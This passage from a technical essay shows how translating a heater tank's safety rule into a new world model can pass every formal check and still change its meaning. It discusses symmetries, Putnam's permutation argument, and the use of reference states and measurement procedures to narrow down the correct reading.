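Engineers can find out what an equivalence check ignores by running it on deliberately altered rules. For the 12-state tank, changing the verdict on one state at a time gives 12 altered rules. Three are weaker than the original because they permit a state that it forbids, and nine are stricter because they forbid a state that it permits. Without the interlock, the check rejects all 12. With the interlock, it still rejects the nine stricter rules but accepts the three weaker ones, which shows that it ignores exactly the states the original rule was written to forbid.

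Tests of a check should also include edits that preserve meaning, such as rewriting a rule as On → ¬CoreHigh. Otherwise a check that rejects every edited rule would get a perfect score. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle in a benchmark of 3,234 requirements and formal statements. In 1,029 of them, the formal text had visibly changed but its meaning had not.

To guard against trivial equivalence in Dafny, a language for verified programs, Amster and colleagues kept a rewritten specification only if the verifier proved it equivalent to the original and could not prove its guarantee false. Without the second condition, any two impossible guarantees would count as equivalent. An engineer who alters the tank's rule must also check that the rule cannot be proved in W′. The Dafny part of the benchmark also contains 182 mismatched pairs, all of which still pass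 verification.

Their tool, claimcheck, uses two language models instead of an equivalence proof. One describes the formal statement in English without seeing the requirement, and the other compares that description with the requirement. The score is the average of the share of faithful statements that the tool accepts and the share of unfaithful ones that it rejects. Claimcheck scores between 87.9% and 93.1% across four formal languages. A single language model that has the same hints but sees both texts at once scores between 83.0% and 88.9%.

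Such a comparison could detect an empty rule even if W′ contained an interlock, because an accurate description of "true" would be that the rule forbids nothing. But claimcheck still makes mistakes in both directions, and it gives no checkable proof of its verdict. The engineers can also use altered rules here to measure the error rate on their own specifications, at least for the kinds of alteration they thought to try.

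## Different translations that pass the same checks

Even a sound set of checks can accept two translations that mean different things. For example, in the 12-state tank without the alarm, the wall is never hotter than the core. One engineer translates Low, Ok and High as the core sensor's three readings, and another translates them as the wall sensor's. Both leave On unchanged.

In the old world model W, the temperature has exactly one of three values. The new model W′ proves the same of each sensor's reading, so both engineers' translations meet every proof obligation. Neither translation adds a claim about the old tank, because each sensor can give any of its three readings with the heater on or off. All six old states are therefore reducts of new ones under either translation. The same retraction, which treats the sensors as always agreeing, works for both.

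But the translated rules differ. With the heater on, they give these verdicts:

| Core | Wall | Core reading: ¬(CoreHigh ∧ On) | Wall reading: ¬(WallHigh ∧ On) |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | permits | permits |
| ok | low | permits | permits |
| ok | ok | permits | permits |
| high | low | **forbids** | **permits** |
| high | ok | **forbids** | **permits** |
| high | high | forbids | forbids |

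Both rules permit every state in which the heater is off. The core reading therefore forbids three of the 12 states, and the wall reading forbids one. They disagree on the two states in which the heater is on and the core is high but the wall is not.

This problem remains even when W′ distinguishes the two rules, unlike the trivial equivalences of the previous section. Both translations are faithful interpretations, so W′ proves an old sentence's translation under one reading exactly when it proves the translation under the other. A check based only on which translated sentences W′ proves therefore can't decide between the two readings.

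There are many other candidates. Suppose On stays On and each temperature becomes a formula about the two sensors. Up to equivalence, such a translation labels each of the six possible pairs of readings as low, ok or high. If every pair gets exactly one label, there are 3⁶ = 729 labellings, and all of them meet the obligations. Of these, 540 use all three labels and so are also conservative. Many are absurd, such as those that label the tank high when both sensors read low.

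### Symmetries of a theory

Some of this freedom comes from symmetry. A theory has a symmetry if it has an interpretation in itself that another interpretation can undo, such as a swap of two notions.

Rabe gives an example from algebra. The theory of semigroups has one operation, ∘, and one axiom, associativity:

(x ∘ y) ∘ z = x ∘ (y ∘ z)

Reversing the arguments, so that x ∘ y becomes y ∘ x, turns the axiom into

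z ∘ (y ∘ x) = (z ∘ y) ∘ x,

which is associativity again, with the sides exchanged and the variables renamed. Reversing the arguments twice restores every sentence.

Suppose a plant's operating procedures form a semigroup, where x ∘ y means "do x, then y". A translation that reverses the order still satisfies the associativity axiom, but it turns "fill the tank, then switch on the heater" into "switch on the heater, then fill the tank".

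The same thing happens with any symmetry s of a new theory T′. Interpretations compose, so following an interpretation σ of the old theory in T′ with s gives another interpretation. If T′ proves s(σ(φ)), then applying the inverse of s shows that T′ also proves σ(φ). So if σ is faithful, σ followed by s is faithful too.

In the 18-state tank, where the two sensors are independent, exchanging "Core" and "Wall" in every symbol is a symmetry that maps the core reading to the wall reading. In the 12-state tank this exchange is not a symmetry, because it would make the core never hotter than the wall. But W′ still has a symmetry that exchanges the sensors and also exchanges low with high. It swaps the axioms WallHigh → CoreHigh and CoreLow → WallLow, which together mean that the wall is never hotter than the core.

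W has a matching symmetry, which exchanges Low and High. Applying this symmetry, then the core reading, then the symmetry of W′ gives the wall reading. In these steps, High becomes Low, then CoreLow, then WallHigh.

Some rival translations don't arise from a symmetry. A third engineer might blend the sensors, calling the tank's temperature high if one sensor reads high and the other at least ok, low if one reads low and the other at most ok, and ok otherwise. Each temperature covers two pairs of readings, whereas under the core reading low covers one pair, ok two and high three. Symmetries only rearrange states, so they can't turn one set of counts into the other. The blended reading passes every check, and its rule forbids two states.

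### Permutation arguments

Philosophers have used the same kind of rearrangement to ask how words refer to anything at all, most famously in Hilary Putnam's permutation argument. Button and Walsh (2015) describe the construction behind it in *Structure and Categoricity*. Rearranging a model's objects, and reinterpreting every name and predicate to match, produces another model in which exactly the same sentences are true.

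Suppose a plant has two tanks, and only tank 1 is hot. The theory contains two sentences, High(main) and ¬High(spare).

| Symbol | Intended meaning | Permuted meaning |
|---|---|---|
| main | tank 1 | tank 2 |
| spare | tank 2 | tank 1 |
| High | applies to tank 1 | applies to tank 2 |

Both sentences are true under either meaning, although "high" in the right-hand column applies to the cold tank. In Putnam's own example, if there are as many cats as cherries, the words can be reinterpreted so that "cat" refers to cherries and every sentence keeps its truth value. Button points out in *The Metamathematics of Putnam's Model-Theoretic Arguments* that adding more sentences in the same language can't distinguish the two models, because they have the same structure.

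Button's *The Limits of Realism* (2013) explains that Putnam used the argument against a form of realism which holds that truth is a correspondence between words and a mind-independent world. A realist of this kind has to say which of the many possible correspondences is the right one. Putnam did not conclude that words lack definite meanings.

One answer is that causes fix reference, since cats, not cherries, prompt people to say "cat". Putnam replied that this is "just more theory". A permutation can reinterpret the word "cause" along with all the others, so "causes fix reference" remains true.

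The main objection to this move is that it confuses a constraint with a description of the constraint. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, argues that an acceptable interpretation has to conform to the constraint itself, not merely make our account of it true. If causal links fix reference, an interpretation on which "cat" refers to cherries breaks those links, however it interprets the word "cause". Lewis himself preferred another constraint, that words refer where possible to things and classes with natural boundaries, not to arbitrary collections.

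Both constraints have difficulties. Button notes that it is hard to specify which causal links count, and that there may be no single most natural interpretation. Button and Walsh add that causes do not obviously help much with mathematical words such as "27".

The core and wall readings differ from permuted models in two respects. A permutation may reinterpret every word at once, whereas both engineers keep the meaning of On fixed, so a further axiom relating temperature to fixed terms can distinguish their readings. The two readings also lead to different verdicts on two states of the tank, so the choice between them has practical consequences.

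But Lewis's reply is less decisive for the tank than for cats and cherries, because both sensors have causal links to the liquid and both measure natural quantities. Lewis accepts that a word may fit two candidates equally well, in which case it refers to both. He cites Hartry Field's example of Newton's word "mass", which could correspond to either rest mass or relativistic mass in the theory of relativity. If a pump kept the old tank well mixed, its core and wall were always at the same temperature, and "the temperature is high" may have been ambiguous in the same way.

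### More axioms and reference states

Engineers can narrow the choice by adding axioms that link temperature to other terms, or by recording the correct verdict for particular states. The table shows how many of the 540 translations remain after each addition.

| Addition | Translations left | Core reading | Wall reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 540 | passes | passes |
| Alarm axiom, with the new alarm wired to the wall | 30 | fails | passes |
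| Decomposition axiom, with the hazard in the core | 12 | passes | fails |
| Both axioms | 0 | fails | fails |
| Verdict: no heating when both sensors read high | 180 | passes | passes |
| Verdict: no heating when the core is high and the wall low | 180 | passes | fails |
| The core rule's verdicts for all six pairs of readings with the heater on | 6 | passes | fails |

As in the earlier alarm example, the alarm axiom forces High to mean that the wall is high. The 30 remaining translations differ only in how they divide the other five pairs between low and ok, so they all give the rule ¬(WallHigh ∧ On). The checks now determine the safety rule, but it is the wrong rule if the liquid overheats in the core, because the axiom describes how an installer wired the alarm, not the hazard.

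An axiom about the hazard is more useful. If the liquid can decompose only at a high temperature, W contains Decomposing → High and W′ contains Decomposing → CoreHigh. Translating High as a high wall temperature then fails, because W′ allows the liquid to decompose in the core while the wall is ok. All 12 surviving translations ban heating whenever the core is high, and six of them also ban it for one other pair of readings.

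If the engineers include both axioms, no translation passes. This failure reveals that the alarm responds to a different part of the tank from the one where the liquid decomposes. With only the alarm axiom, the engineers would have had no warning of this mismatch.

Other axioms exclude only obviously wrong translations. For example, the engineers might add an axiom to both world models that heating never lowers the temperature, which in W′ would apply to each sensor. This axiom rules out the translation that swaps low and high, but the core and wall readings both satisfy it.

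Reference states work only if the engineers choose them well. Only two of the 12 states separate the core rule from the wall rule, so someone who picks three states at random misses both in 120 of the 220 possible choices. A solver can search for a state that satisfies one rule and violates the other, but it needs both rules as input, so someone has to think of the core reading first.

The verdicts must also come from a source other than the translation. An engineer who derives the verdicts from σ(S) will confirm σ however bad it is. For the tank, they could come from an analysis of when the liquid decomposes. Six verdicts are then enough to determine the rule, but a plant with many tanks and sensors would have far too many states to judge one by one.

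### Measuring the old quantity

The specification can also include a procedure for deciding whether each symbol applies. For High, the procedure might be to check whether a thermometer at the centre of the tank, at half depth, reads at least 80 °C. This settles the choice between core and wall. It also reveals the change in threshold from 80 °C to 90 °C, which the obligations did not detect when neither theory mentioned a threshold.

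If nobody recorded a procedure, the engineers can run the old sensor beside the new ones before removing it, without overheating the tank. When the core is ok and the wall is low, the old sensor reads ok if it tracks the core and low if it tracks the wall. It also reads low if it gives the blended reading, so the engineers need a state in which the core is high and the wall is not to distinguish the wall reading from the blended one. They can produce that state with the heater off if the core is still hot from earlier heating, but a trial that never reaches it cannot distinguish the two readings.

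Lewis's distinction applies here too. Suppose the engineers turn the procedure into an axiom, High ↔ t₁ ≥ 80, where t₁ is the central thermometer's reading in °C. The translator must then map t₁ too, and could map it to the wall thermometer's reading. If the new world model defines WallHigh by the same threshold, the obligation still holds. The procedure constrains the meaning of High only if someone goes to the tank and checks which thermometer supplies t₁.

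### Reviewing the mapping

A reviewer who knows the plant can inspect the mapping directly, but could easily approve either "High becomes WallHigh" or "High becomes CoreHigh", because the two lines look equally plausible. The question "May the heater run while the core is high and the wall is ok?" is more revealing. A process engineer can answer it without knowing any logic, and the answer rules out one of the two readings.

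The review adds little if the reviewer shares the translator's assumptions. If both believe the pump keeps the whole tank at one temperature, they will treat the disputed states as impossible. One precaution is to ask the reviewer for a verdict before revealing which translation the engineers chose. Another is to ask why heating at a high temperature was forbidden, since the reason may show which part of the tank matters even when the old word "temperature" does not.

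### Mistakes in the original specification

A correct translation can also produce a dangerous rule. Suppose the old sensor measured the temperature at the wall, but the liquid overheats in the core. The old rule already allowed heating when the core was hot and the wall was cooler, but its vocabulary had no separate terms for the two temperatures. Translating "temperature" as wall temperature preserves the old rule exactly, so the new rule allows heating in the same dangerous case.

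The new rule is the same whether the old sensor was at the wall or in the core, but the error is different:

| Old sensor | Where the liquid overheats | The rule ¬(WallHigh ∧ On) is |
|---|---|---|
| core | core | a mistranslation of a sound rule |
| wall | core | an accurate translation of a faulty rule |
| wall | wall | an accurate translation of a sound rule |
| core | wall | a mistranslation that happens to fit the hazard |

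Running the old and new sensors side by side tests whether the translation is accurate, so the faulty rule in the second row passes. When judged by the hazard, the new rule fails in the first two rows, but this doesn't show whether the fault lies in the translation or in the original.

The engineers need to know where the old sensor was, because the repairs differ. If it was in the core, they can correct the mapping and keep the old specification. If it was at the wall, they have to change the requirement and record the change as deliberate. They should also warn anyone who still uses the old requirement on a similar tank.
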